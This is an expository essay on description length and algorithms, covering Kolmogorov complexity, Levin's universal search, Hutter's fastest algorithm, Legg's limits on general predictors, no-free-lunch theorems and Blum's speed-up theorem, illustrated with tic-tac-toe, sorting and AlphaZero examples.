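# Do effective algorithms have short descriptions, and can goal-directed agents find them?

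## What does it mean for an effective algorithm to have a short description?

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow mechanically. Some algorithms that work on a wide range of problems take only a few lines of code. Others work well because of the large amount of data that comes with the code, such as a table of stored answers or the millions of numerical weights in a trained neural network. The description length of a method is the number of bits in a program that specifies it, including any tables or weights it needs. We can use this measure to ask whether methods that work well across many problems tend to have short descriptions, and whether a process that optimises for a goal (a person, evolution, a machine-learning system) would tend to find those short descriptions or something longer.

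Both questions go back to the early decades of computing. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a theory of induction, the inference from past observations to future ones. His theory gives an explanation more weight the shorter the program that expresses it. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, that a system that solves problems by manipulating symbols, whether a brain or a computer, generates candidate solutions and modifies them step by step until one passes a test. Because such a system has limited time, it needs heuristics, which are quick rules for choosing what to try next. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have argued over whether training, if it favours compact solutions, tends to produce networks that search in this way themselves.

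### Two programs for tic-tac-toe

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) compares two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. One is a program that takes the rules and the current board and applies minimax, which plays out every continuation to the end, scores the final positions, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. The other looks up the board in a giant table that lists a move for every position.

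The lookup table gets much longer as the board grows. A three-by-three board has $3^9 = 19{,}683$ arrangements of crosses, noughts and blanks (many of them impossible in real play), and naming one square out of nine takes four bits, so a plain table takes about 79,000 bits, or ten kilobytes. A four-by-four board takes about 172 million bits, and a five-by-five board over four trillion. The minimax program stays the same except for one number, the width of the board. But it takes much longer to run than the table, which needs only one lookup per move on any board, because minimax has to consider up to 362,880 sequences of moves on the three-by-three board and up to 21 trillion on the four-by-four one.

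Shah then reversed the winning condition, so that three in a row loses. Minimax still plays perfectly because the rules are one of its inputs, but the table now loses to almost anyone. The shorter program is also the more general one here, but shortness alone doesn't guarantee this. The rule "take the first empty square" is shorter than minimax and runs on a board of any size, but it plays badly.

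### Measuring the shortest description

The standard measure of the shortest possible description is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal machine $U$, one that can run any program. The complexity of a string $x$ is then the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and halts:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

Any finite object can be $x$ if it is encoded in bits. In the conditional version, $K(x|y)$, the program also receives $y$ as input, and the length of $y$ is not counted. This version suits methods that are given the rules of a game. Neither definition includes running time.

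Because of that omission, the tic-tac-toe table has low Kolmogorov complexity even though it is long, since a short program can run minimax on every position and print the moves. Most tables can't be shortened this way. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the usual counting argument in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*: short programs are scarce, so fewer than one in $2^c$ of all strings of a given length has a program at least $c$ bits shorter than itself. For ten bits, that is fewer than one string in a thousand. A table of good moves can be compressed only if some regularity in the problem produced it. Newell and Simon similarly argued that if solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no way of generating candidates can beat blind trial.

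Changing $U$, that is, the programming language, changes the complexity of $x$ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. Solomonoff pointed out that a universal machine can imitate any other machine once it receives a fixed string of "translation instructions", which we would now call an interpreter. Suppose the shortest program for $x$ in language B has 500 bits, and an interpreter for B written in language A has 2,000 bits. The interpreter followed by the program is a program for $x$ in A, so the complexity of $x$ in A is at most 2,500 bits. The 2,000 bits are the same for every $x$. An interpreter for A written in B gives a similar bound in the other direction.

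The size of the constant in practice is less settled, and Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) collect opinions on it in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* Andrey Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would leave the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. Leonid Levin pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only a constant of tens of bits is tolerable. For example, a prior (a probability distribution over programs, held before anyone examines the problem) might give each program a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$. If changing the language makes one program 300 bits longer, its weight falls by a factor of about $10^{90}$. Bauwens and colleagues recall that interpreters for fairly rich languages once fitted into several kilobytes,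 and from this rough analogy they estimate the constants at $10^4$ to $10^5$ bits.

Very small languages reduce the number of bits added by switching languages, but they also make the programs shorter. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, John Tromp describes a language he designed in 2004 to make such constants concrete. Its programs have only three kinds of parts, which are function definitions (written 00), applications of one function to another (01), and variables (a run of ones closed by a zero). The four-bit program 0010 copies its input, so any string can be described in at most its own length plus four bits. A program that generates the prime numbers takes 167 bits, and an interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes 232. An interpreter for Brainfuck, another minimal language, takes 829 bits in a byte-based variant. Moving a program over from Brainfuck therefore adds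 at most 829 bits, about five times the length of the prime program. In a second piece, *Most functional*, Tromp reports that his 232-bit interpreter takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, when he writes it in C.

For programs of a few hundred bits, then, "shorter" may reflect little beyond the choice of language, since one can always invent a language in which a favourite method is a single symbol. The comparison means something when people fix the language before they look at the methods, and when the gap between the methods is much larger than the length of any plausible interpreter. By that standard, the three-by-three tic-tac-toe table is a borderline case, because its 79,000 bits fall inside the range that Bauwens and colleagues suggest for the constant. The four-by-four table is far outside that range. The contrast with minimax is robust more because the table grows with the board than because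 of its size on any one board.

No algorithm computes $K$, and every mechanical procedure for proving lower bounds on it has a fixed limit, however complex the string. So although anyone can show that a method is short by writing a short program for it, there is no general way to show that a long program has no short equivalent. Ordinary compression software gives only an upper estimate of $K$, and sometimes a poor one. Tromp has a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones, a string that the standard compressor gzip reduces only to 344 bits.

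### The procedure and what it learns

A short learning procedure can produce a very long result. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, with no data from human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, but the trained networks are large.

In an invented but reasonable example, the training program and the rules of the game take 40 kilobytes, or 320,000 bits, and the network has 100 million weights of two bytes each, or 1.6 billion bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is then at most about 320,000 bits, plus a few more for the seed of the random-number generator, because one program can run the training and print the weights. The network that chooses the moves is 5,000 times longer than the program that produces it.

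Which figure to use depends on the question. The 320,000 bits describe a procedure that trains before its first move, so its running time includes all of training. The 1.6 billion bits describe the trained network that plays, and this is the figure to use when asking whether a trained system contains a compact method or a large store of particulars. The smaller figure is possible only because AlphaZero generates its own experience. For a network trained on human text, the description must include that text as well as the training code.

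Finzi and colleagues regard the small figure as a defect in the classical theory because, taken at face value, it implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing from self-play, a conclusion they reject. Their alternative, epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. One can accept their objection without adopting their measure, since a quantity that ignores running time does not distinguish between having an answer and having a slow procedure for computing it.

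### Length against running time

Length alone can be misleading, because a short, correct program can be too slow to use. Bogosort, which repeatedly shuffles a list until it is in order, is about as simple as a correct sorting program can be. For $n$ different items it needs $n!$ shuffles on average, which for 20 items is about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, or 77 years at a billion shuffles per second. Merge sort divides the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. It takes a few more lines of code, but needs at most 69 comparisons for 20 items.

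Newell and Simon describe a problem as a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Bogosort fits this description, but its generator makes no use of the test. Their example is the equation $AX + B = CX + D$. A solver could guess numbers and substitute them. It could also restrict itself to operations that leave the solution unchanged, and choose the ones that remove a visible difference between the equation and the form $X = E$. It would then subtract $CX$ from both sides, subtract $B$, and divide by $A - C$. The second solver never makes a wrong guess, because its generator already incorporates part of the test. Merge sort is fast for a similar reason, since it only joins pieces that are already in order. In both cases the improvement takes very little code, which gives some support to the idea that effective methods are short, but it depends on a regularity that somebody had already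 noticed.

The constant that limits differences in program length does not limit differences in running time. Tromp timed his prime program as it produced 210 digits. It took 0.04 seconds when run directly, 0.19 seconds under one copy of the self-interpreter, 1.9 seconds under two, 23.5 seconds under three, and nearly five minutes under four. Each copy adds the same 232 bits to the description, but each copy after the first multiplies the running time by ten or twelve. A sensible measure has to count both length and time, as Levin complexity does by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program.

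### Four claims

The statement that effective algorithms have short descriptions, and that agents would find them, combines four claims that can fail separately:

1. A short method exists: some program of modest length solves the problem, given enough time.
2. The method is general: the same program works on a wide class of problems when only the statement of the problem changes.
3. The method is fast enough to finish on the instances that people care about.
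4. An agent that optimises for a goal would find this method, and not a longer one that scores equally well.

Full minimax for chess satisfies the claims about existence and generality but is too slow. Newell and Simon observed that there is a simple test for checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. Programs therefore have to rely on approximate evaluations of positions. Newell and Simon also cite research suggesting that playing at a chess master's level may require about 50,000 stored patterns. If storing patterns is the only way to play fast enough, then chess has a short method, but any effective method is long.

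The claim about finding does not follow from the other three. There are about $2 \times 10^{50}$ strings of 167 bits, so nobody would find Tromp's prime program by trying them one by one. Cryptography provides a harder case. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a short secret seed into a long string. If such generators are as secure as cryptographers conjecture, no efficient test can distinguish that string from random noise, so an observer with realistic computing power could not detect that it has a short description.

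"Finding" covers several processes. Engineers design algorithms, and evolution retains variants that reproduce. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and program search generates code and keeps what passes a test. Each process has found a method only if its product carries out that method. The tic-tac-toe table shows that correct behaviour on familiar cases is weak evidence of this. A change of rules like Shah's is a better check. It also matters who supplied the method. AlphaZero examines possible lines of play before it moves, but its programmers wrote that search procedure, and training produced only the network that guides it.

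## Is there one short program that solves every checkable problem?

One short program can solve a large class of checkable problems. Leonid Levin announced it in a two-page paper in 1973, and it is now called universal search or Levin search. It runs every possible program at once, gives shorter ones more running time, and stops when one prints a correct answer. As problems get larger, its running time grows no faster than that of the best possible program. But it is far too slow for almost any practical use, and much of the later work is about whether it has to be.

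The class consists of checkable problems, for which a fast test can confirm a proposed solution. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), a text from the mid-1980s, gives several examples. We can test a proposed solution of $x + \sin x = 3$ by substituting the number, a proposed integral by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function, and a finished proof by verifying each line. Sorting is also checkable, but choosing a chess move is not, because no known fast test confirms that a move is the best one available. Universal search also can't report that a problem has no solution, and in that case it keeps running.

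### Running every program at once

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, introduces the idea with two programs that explore a game tree, one depth-first and the other breadth-first. Nobody knows which will finish sooner. If we run both at half speed and take the first answer, the total time is at most twice that of the faster program.

With infinitely many programs equal shares are impossible, so the shares have to shrink. Universal search gives a program of $l$ bits a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the time, which is a quarter for a two-bit program and about a thousandth for a ten-bit one. These fractions add up to no more than one as long as no program is the beginning of another, a condition that holds if every program marks its own end. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes a version that works in rounds:

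1. Set a budget of $T$ steps, with $T = 1$ at the start.
2. Run each program of length $l$ for up to $2^{-l}T$ steps, and skip any program whose allowance is less than one step.
3. Check whatever a program prints, and charge the check to that program's allowance.
4. Stop if an answer passes. Otherwise double $T$ and run the programs again.

The procedure consists of a loop, an interpreter and a checker. Tromp's interpreter takes 232 bits in his own language, so a universal searcher in that language would need, at a rough guess, a thousand bits plus the checker for the problem.

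### What the search costs

Suppose that a program $A$ solves a problem $x$, and that running $A$ and checking its answer together take $t_A(x)$ steps. $A$ gets a fraction $2^{-l(A)}$ of the time. Once the search has used $2^{l(A)} \cdot t_A(x)$ steps in total, $A$ has therefore had the steps it needs, and the search ends then unless another program has ended it sooner:

$$t_{\text{search}}(x) \le 2^{l(A)} \cdot t_A(x)$$

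The version that works in rounds can take up to four times as long, because the last budget may be twice what $A$ needed and the earlier budgets together add nearly as much as the last one. The method works even if nobody knows that $A$ exists.

The factor $2^{l(A)}$ is the same for every input, which is why computer scientists call universal search optimal up to a constant. But the constant can be enormous. If the solver is 40 bits long, the length of five characters of text, and needs a million steps, the bound is $2^{40} \times 10^6$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ steps. At a billion steps per second, that takes about 35 years. Each further bit doubles the time, so a 50-bit solver takes about 36,000 years.

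Sorting shows how weak this kind of optimality can be. If merge sort takes 300 bits to describe (an invented but modest figure), universal search sorts any list in at most about $2 \times 10^{90}$ times merge sort's running time. This bound is lower than bogosort's expected running time for long enough lists, because $n!$, the number of shuffles bogosort needs on average, outgrows any fixed multiple of merge sort's running time. The two are equal somewhere between 60 and 70 items, where both exceed $10^{92}$ steps.

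Schmidhuber states the procedure for any probability distribution $P$ over programs, not just one based on length, and the same derivation then gives a factor of $1/P(A)$. Solomonoff justifies the general rule with a gambling problem. A casino offers many bets with the same prize, each with its own price and chance of winning. A gambler who always takes the remaining bet with the highest chance per dollar spends the least, on average, before winning. With computing time in place of dollars, the best order puts the highest probability per unit of time first.

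Solomonoff argues that if someone could put everything known about a problem into those probabilities, the search would come within a factor of two of the fastest possible. He warns that this does not solve artificial intelligence, because somebody still has to supply the knowledge, as the builders of an expert system do. Levin's version, with its weights of $2^{-l}$, suits a searcher who has no such knowledge and bets that a good solver is short. The theorem shows how long the search takes if good solvers are short, but it gives no reason to think that they are.

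### Length plus the logarithm of time

In the bound, one extra bit of program costs as much as a doubling of the running time. Levin complexity builds this exchange rate into a single number. For a solution $w$ to a problem $x$,

$$Kt(w|x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\}$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that produce $w$ from $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the running time of $p$ with the check included. Because $2^{l} \cdot t = 2^{\,l + \log_2 t}$, a program finishes when the total time spent on the search reaches two to the power of this sum. Universal search therefore reaches solutions in order of $Kt$. In a time of about $2^k$ it generates and checks every candidate of complexity up to $k$, as Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, the text of a talk from 2021, explains.

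In the 40-bit example, a million steps count for about 20 bits, so the solution has a $Kt$ of at most 60. A 50-bit program that runs for a thousand steps would reach its answer at about the same time, and so would a 30-bit program that runs for a billion.

The length of the solution matters much less. A short solution can't be very hard to find, because a short program can print it, but a two-page proof that depends on an obscure trick may still have a higher $Kt$ than a 200-page proof that a simple routine can generate. Levin also likes the measure because it applies to single cases. One can ask how hard it is to find a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas the usual theory of computational complexity rates only whole families of problems.

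### Whether a cleverer search can avoid the factor

If exactly one program of $l$ bits works, and a test shows only whether a program passes, then a failed test doesn't help choose among the remaining programs. Any method must try about half of the $2^l$ programs on average, so the factor $2^l$ is close to the best possible.

Many searches get more information than that, such as a score for how much of a target sequence each candidate reproduces. Silva's preprint *The program is still there* (2026) proves that in the worst case the score doesn't help. In one example, a program has $k$ blanks, each of which can hold a 0 or a 1. The program doubles a running total $k$ times and subtracts the next digit each time, so the target encodes a $k$-digit binary number. Because the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, every wrong filling of the blanks scores zero, even if only one digit is wrong. A search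 by score needs $(2^k+1)/2$ attempts on average, about 550 billion for 40 blanks. But anyone who looks at the first number in the target can recover all 40 digits with a few arithmetic operations per digit.

Silva counts Levin search among the methods that use only scores. This is correct if the programs run without input. If each program receives the target, as in the derivation of the bound above, then one of them does the arithmetic that recovers the digits, and its length hardly depends on $k$. Universal search would then find the digits for 40 blanks or 4,000 in time that grows slowly with $k$, but it would first have to find the arithmetic routine by blind trial.

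### Searching through proofs

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, converted most of this multiplicative overhead into an additive one. His algorithm also works on problems without a fast check. He gives the example of matrix multiplication, where he knew of no way to check a product that was faster than computing it, so universal search has no advantage.

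The algorithm starts from a specification of the problem, or from a slow program $p^*$ that solves it, and divides its time among three processes:

- Ten per cent goes to listing all the proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof establishes that some program $p$ always gives the same output as $p^*$, and that its running time never exceeds a bound $t_p$, the pair goes on a list.
- Another ten per cent goes to working out the listed time bounds for the current input, so that the algorithm always knows which program has the lowest.
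- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running the program that currently has the lowest bound, first for one step, then from the beginning for two, four, eight and so on, until a run finishes.

For every program $p$ that has such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to compute the bound itself, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on the input. Only one candidate at a time gets a large share, so the number of rival programs no longer multiplies the running time. Hutter could bring the 5 down to just over 4, and Schmidhuber, in whose group he worked, reports that he later reached a factor just above 1. If a method exists that multiplies $n \times n$ matrices in time proportional to $n^2 \log n$, and someone could in principle prove it, Hutter's algorithm already comes within a factor of five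 of it on large enough matrices, although nobody has discovered the method.

The constants can be enormous because the algorithm has to list all the shorter proofs before it reaches the right one. The constant $c_p$ is roughly $40 \cdot 2^{\,l+1} \cdot l^2$, where $l$ is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is less than two lines of text, this is more than $10^{308}$ steps. The list of proofs is the same for every input, so a machine that stored it would have to generate it only once, but no machine could complete that many steps.

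Hutter's result considers only programs that have a proof of correctness. Without this restriction, it would conflict with Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. The result works best when the time bound is quick to compute. Where no such bound exists, the multiplicative factor rises to $5 + d_p$, and $d_p$ is exponential in the length of the program and its time bound. The theorem does not help with loosely specified problems.

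Hutter concludes that if the algorithm is given the shortest program that provably computes a function as $p^*$, the combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than that program. It is also as fast as any provable rival, up to the same factor and constants. A program therefore doesn't need to be long to be fast on large enough inputs. But the short program has to rediscover the better method while it runs, and the calculation for the 1,000-bit proof shows how long that can take. At realistic input sizes, a longer program that already contains the better method saves that time.

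### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin's and Hutter's algorithms both start from nothing on every new problem. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system that reuses earlier solutions. It works through a series of tasks and stores each successful program in memory that later programs can call or copy but can't overwrite. On each new task it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one, and the other half on fresh programs. If an old solution helps, a new program can call it in a few instructions, so the new program is short and the search reaches it early. If the old solutions are useless, splitting the time at most doubles the length of the search.

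In the experiment, the system first had to write $k$ ones followed by $k$ twos, for every $k$ up to 30. It found a general program in about seven hours on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then gave it the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $k$ disks has $2^k - 1$ moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. Within a few more days, the system found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. The program begins by using the earlier solution to change the probabilities of the instructions that follow, which made the search about 1,000 times faster.

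A factor of 1,000 corresponds to about ten bits. That saving is real but small compared with the hundreds of bits in an ordinary program, and the system had other help. Schmidhuber supplied a programming language with ready-made instructions for recursion and for the puzzle itself, and he chose a warm-up task whose solution was useful for the harder one. The experiment shows that universal search is practical when the part left to find is very short. Schmidhuber also expects useful pieces to become harder to locate as the store of old solutions grows, so how far experience can shrink the constant is still an open question.

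### How large do the constants have to be?

Levin doubts that the constant factors in universal search must be hopelessly large. His short note "Universal Heuristics", in *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures*, starts from the fact that people solve problems for which evolution never prepared them, such as finding mathematical proofs or patterns in the behaviour of particles. He takes the variety of these achievements as a sign that people have some fairly universal methods. Universal search is also a universal method, but the proof of its optimality ignores constant factors. Nothing is known about how large these factors have to be, though they are completely unreasonable in simple implementations.

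Levin turns this into a precise question about problems such as three-colouring, which means colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ. Every other checkable problem can be translated into this one. Universal search yields a three-colouring algorithm that no rival can beat by more than a constant factor on any set of networks. Levin asks whether every algorithm for the problem has some rival that is ten times faster on infinitely many networks. If not, a single general method comes within a factor of ten of any specialised rival on all but finitely many networks. The question is still open.

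A small constant would require an extremely economical programming language, because every wasted bit doubles the search time, and 30 wasted bits would slow the search by a factor of about a billion. Bauwens and colleagues recall that Levin once specified such a language and thought its constant would not exceed several tens of bits. As far as they can tell, nobody has used it since. Levin suspects that the brain has such a language built in, since people largely agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, though he calls this "just a feeling".

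Human success is weak evidence for small constants. Fermat's Last Theorem took many people more than 350 years, and a list of achievements leaves out the problems nobody has solved. Mathematicians also start from an enormous number of known results. Levin partly allows for this by letting the program in his note consult any relevant information available, including a library or the Internet. But then the constant may be small more because of the information in the library than because people have a universal method for solving problems.

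Other critics think that the approach is too general to be useful. Wolff (2015), who promotes a rival theory in *The SP Theory of Intelligence*, objects that universal search is hard to turn into working models and that human intelligence doesn't reduce to well-defined problems. He adds that people usually need reasonably good answers, whereas this research concentrates on ideal ones. The last objection is the weakest, because Solomonoff's version also covers tasks such as designing the cheapest rocket one can within five years. The objection about well-defined problems is harder to answer, because Levin's and Hutter's theorems both depend on an exact statement of what counts as a solution.

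Supporters largely agree with critics about practicality. Schmidhuber says that both algorithms may be viewed as "academic exercises". He notes that constant factors can matter, since the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre race is also only a constant factor slower than the winner.

The theorem still guarantees that, up to that constant, one short program is as fast as any specialised solver on every checkable problem that has a solution. If P = NP, meaning that every checkable problem has a solver that runs in polynomial time, then universal search is already such a solver. A short general method certainly exists, so anyone who argues that a powerful general method must be long has to argue from running times on problems of realistic size.

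## Must a powerful general method be long?

A short general method exists for checkable problems, but it is slow. For prediction, Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited time and data. This result mostly doesn't require general methods for practical problems to be long, because the sequences that force a predictor to be long take an enormous amount of time to produce. A short predictor can learn all the sequences that are produced within a known time limit, although slowly.

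### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Legg applies Kolmogorov complexity to infinite sequences of zeros and ones that some program can print. A predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and always produces a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point, however late.

Take any predictor $p$ and build a sequence $\omega$ by always writing the opposite of its guess. If $p$ guesses 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last symbol it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and $p$ is wrong every time. A program that prints $\omega$ needs only a copy of $p$ and a loop that flips the guesses. The loop has the same length $c$ for every predictor, so

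$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

Suppose that $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It doesn't learn $\omega$, so the complexity of $\omega$ is greater than $n$, and therefore $K(p) > n - c$. If the loop takes 100 bits (an invented figure), a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits must have a complexity of more than 900 bits.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to give formal rules for induction (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). The argument also works against predictors that give probabilities, since one can always choose a next symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Therefore, no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Solomonoff's ideal predictor does, but no program computes it, and Sterkenburg points out that every computable approximation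 of it fails to learn some computable sequence.

Legg's bound applies to predictors that must learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. A very short predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. The program "always guess 0" learns any sequence that begins with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever. This is a weak example, because mistakes on the first million digits don't count. A better one is a short program that looks for a repeating block. It can learn the endless repetition of any block, however long and random, because it copies the block from the data and doesn't need to have it in its own description.

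### What the extra bits contain

Legg also showed that a predictor of slightly more than $n$ bits is enough to learn every sequence that a program of up to $n$ bits can generate. His predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel and follows one whose output matches the symbols so far. But some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more. No general test distinguishes these from programs that are merely slow, so the predictor cannot determine when to stop waiting.

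Legg's solution is to store one number, $h$, the number of these programs that print forever. The predictor waits until $h$ programs have printed enough symbols and then guesses. Once the sequence is long enough, those $h$ programs are exactly the ones that print forever, and the predictor settles on the right output.

Since $h$ is less than $2^{n+1}$, writing it takes about $n+1$ bits, plus a few to mark where it ends. For $n = 1{,}000$, the total is about 1,021 bits. The loop, the interpreter and the comparison have the same length for every $n$, so $h$ makes up nearly all of this predictor. The predictor uses $h$ to determine which programs run forever, a version of the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. The number is unrelated to the patterns that are common in data.

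### Sequences with a time limit

The predictor doesn't need $h$ if the sequences come with a known time limit. Suppose that the program behind the sequence, the source, has at most $n$ bits and prints its first $k$ symbols within $T(k)$ steps. A predictor can then work as follows:

1. After $k$ symbols, run every program of up to $n$ bits for $T(k+1)$ steps.
2. Discard every program that has not printed $k+1$ symbols by then, or whose first $k$ symbols differ from the observed ones.
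3. Guess the next symbol that most of the remaining programs print.

A program that exceeds the time limit can't be the source, so the predictor never has to wait for it. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining programs but never the source, so the predictor makes at most $n$ mistakes. The predictor must contain the number $n$, which takes about ten bits for $n = 1{,}000$, and a rule for the time limit, which is short for limits such as $k^2$ or $2^k$. The rest has a fixed length. But each guess requires running $2^{n+1} - 1$ programs.

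The sequence that contradicts this predictor still has a short program. But that program has to run the predictor to print each symbol, which takes far longer than the limit allows, so the predictor is not required to learn the sequence. Legg notes that his argument also works for measures of complexity that count time, because flipping a guess takes almost no time. A predictor that stays within the limit, with a little time to spare for the flip, therefore still needs about $n$ bits, and a shorter one has to be slower than the programs for the sequences it learns.

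The factor of $2^n$ can also turn up elsewhere. A predictor could try one program at a time and move to the next whenever the current one fails, which makes each guess cheap but allows an enormous number of mistakes. Or someone could work out in advance where the outputs of the programs diverge and store the majority's choice at each of those points in a table. For $n = 40$, the three designs compare roughly like this:

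| Predictor | Length | Programs run per guess | Most mistakes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among all programs | short | 2.2 trillion | 40 |
| One program at a time | short | 1 | 2.2 trillion |
| Table built in advance | about 90 trillion bits | 1 | 40 |

A short program could also build the table before its first guess, so it would search only once, much as AlphaZero trains before its first move. More sophisticated predictors can do better when the sources have more structure. But if cryptographic pseudorandom generators are secure, no predictor can keep its length, running time and number of mistakes all modest for every source.

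Legg describes one fixed predictor that doesn't need to be given $n$. It learns every sequence, however complex, that some program prints with fewer than $2^k$ steps before the $k$-th symbol for all large enough $k$. After $k$ symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to $k$ bits for $2^{k+1}$ steps each. After 30 symbols that is about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ steps, or 146 years at a billion steps per second. The result also holds if $2^k$ is replaced with a much faster-growing limit, such as $2^{2^k}$. Legg concludes that the sequences that only long predictors can learn are "practically impossible to compute".

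Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, conclude from the same proofs that no implementable general algorithm can learn all computable data. This is correct, but a learner can be short if it is allowed to be slow and its data come only from processes that finish in a reasonable time. Legg says that limiting only the time allowed for the sequences makes the problem trivial. He suggests that a useful theory might have to restrict the predictors as well, and perhaps count how quickly they learn, which is much harder to analyse.

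### Predictors that nobody can verify

Legg also proved that beyond a certain complexity, nobody can identify powerful predictors by mathematical proof. Take a formal system that proves no false statements, and suppose that for some large $n$ it contains a proof that a particular program $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. A short program could then find such a predictor by listing all proofs in order, stopping at the first one of this kind, and printing the predictor it is about. This search program contains the axioms, a loop and the number $n$, so its length is a constant plus roughly $\log_2 n$ bits, and the predictor it prints can't have a greater complexity than that. But any predictor that learns all these sequences has a complexity above $n - c$, which is far more when $n$ is large. So no such proof can exist for large $n$.

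Legg estimates that the limit is around $n = 1{,}000$ for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. He infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

The conclusion depends on the same extreme sequences as his main theorem. With a time limit, the voting predictor needs only a constant plus about $\log_2 n$ bits, so there is no contradiction. An ordinary proof, valid for every $n$, shows that the predictor works and makes at most $n$ mistakes.

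### No free lunch

A better-known argument against general methods uses the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for classification, in which an algorithm sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the rest. Suppose that the labels are 0 and 1, and that every way of labelling the items is equally likely. If there are four items and the algorithm has seen two labels, the other two items can be labelled in four equally likely ways, and any pair of guesses gets one right on average. However many items there are, the labels already seen carry no information about the others, so every algorithm gets half of the unseen items wrong on average.

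This applies equally to long and short methods, since one with a terabyte of stored knowledge would also score one half. So the theorem shows that a good method must make some assumption about which problems are likely, but not that the method must be long.

Treating all problems as equally likely is a strong assumption. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. By the counting argument for strings, very few labellings have a description much shorter than themselves, so an average over all labellings is almost entirely over noise.

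Lattimore and Hutter replace equal likelihood with Solomonoff's prior, which favours labellings with short programs. They prove that a very modest algorithm then beats chance. If all the labels it has seen are 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise it uses a rule that is right at least half the time on average. This works because the all-ones labelling has a short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight however many items there are. The share of the labellings that begin the same way and then deviate shrinks towards zero.

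They call this result "extremely weak" because the gain over chance may be tiny. They also present an algorithm that does well on all compressible problems if the training data are good, but no program can compute its answers exactly. Their results cover only classification. They say optimisation is more complex because a method's choices affect what it observes next.

The rule "prefer labellings with short programs" takes very few bits to state. If a general method needs no other assumption about the data, its assumptions add little to its length. Sterkenburg doubts that the rule has much content. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of universal machine, and every predictor favours what is simple in some language. Preferring simplicity therefore means little until someone picks the language, and that choice is a restrictive assumption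 about the data. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a given method assumes and where those assumptions are appropriate.

Sterkenburg's objection is sound, but it doesn't establish how many bits the assumption takes. If one ordinary programming language, chosen in advance, works for many subjects, the assumption takes no more bits than an interpreter, which can be very short. If each subject needs a language with its own concepts already built in, the definitions of those concepts count towards the description length, and a general method has to include all of them. We can't tell from the theorems which case holds, because that depends on what the problems people care about have in common.

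### Problems with no fastest program

Hutter's algorithm avoids Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem by considering only programs with proofs. Blum proved that for any computable amount of speed-up, such as from $t$ steps to $\log_2 t$, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. On a large input where one program takes $2^{100}$ steps, the other takes at most 100. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and so on. The running time on a given input never falls to zero, because each new program may be faster only on larger inputs.

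The construction, which resembles Legg's, goes through the inputs in order. For each input, it finds the earliest program in a fixed list that answers too quickly, defines the correct answer to be something else, and crosses that program off. Any program that is too fast too often is therefore wrong on some input. Computing the correct answers requires simulating the programs on the list, and the early ones take the longest because the definition of "too quickly" is strictest for them. But at most a hundred of the crossings-out involve the first hundred programs, so a program that stores these in a table can skip simulating the first hundred, which makes it much faster on all later inputs. A table for the first thousand makes it faster still.

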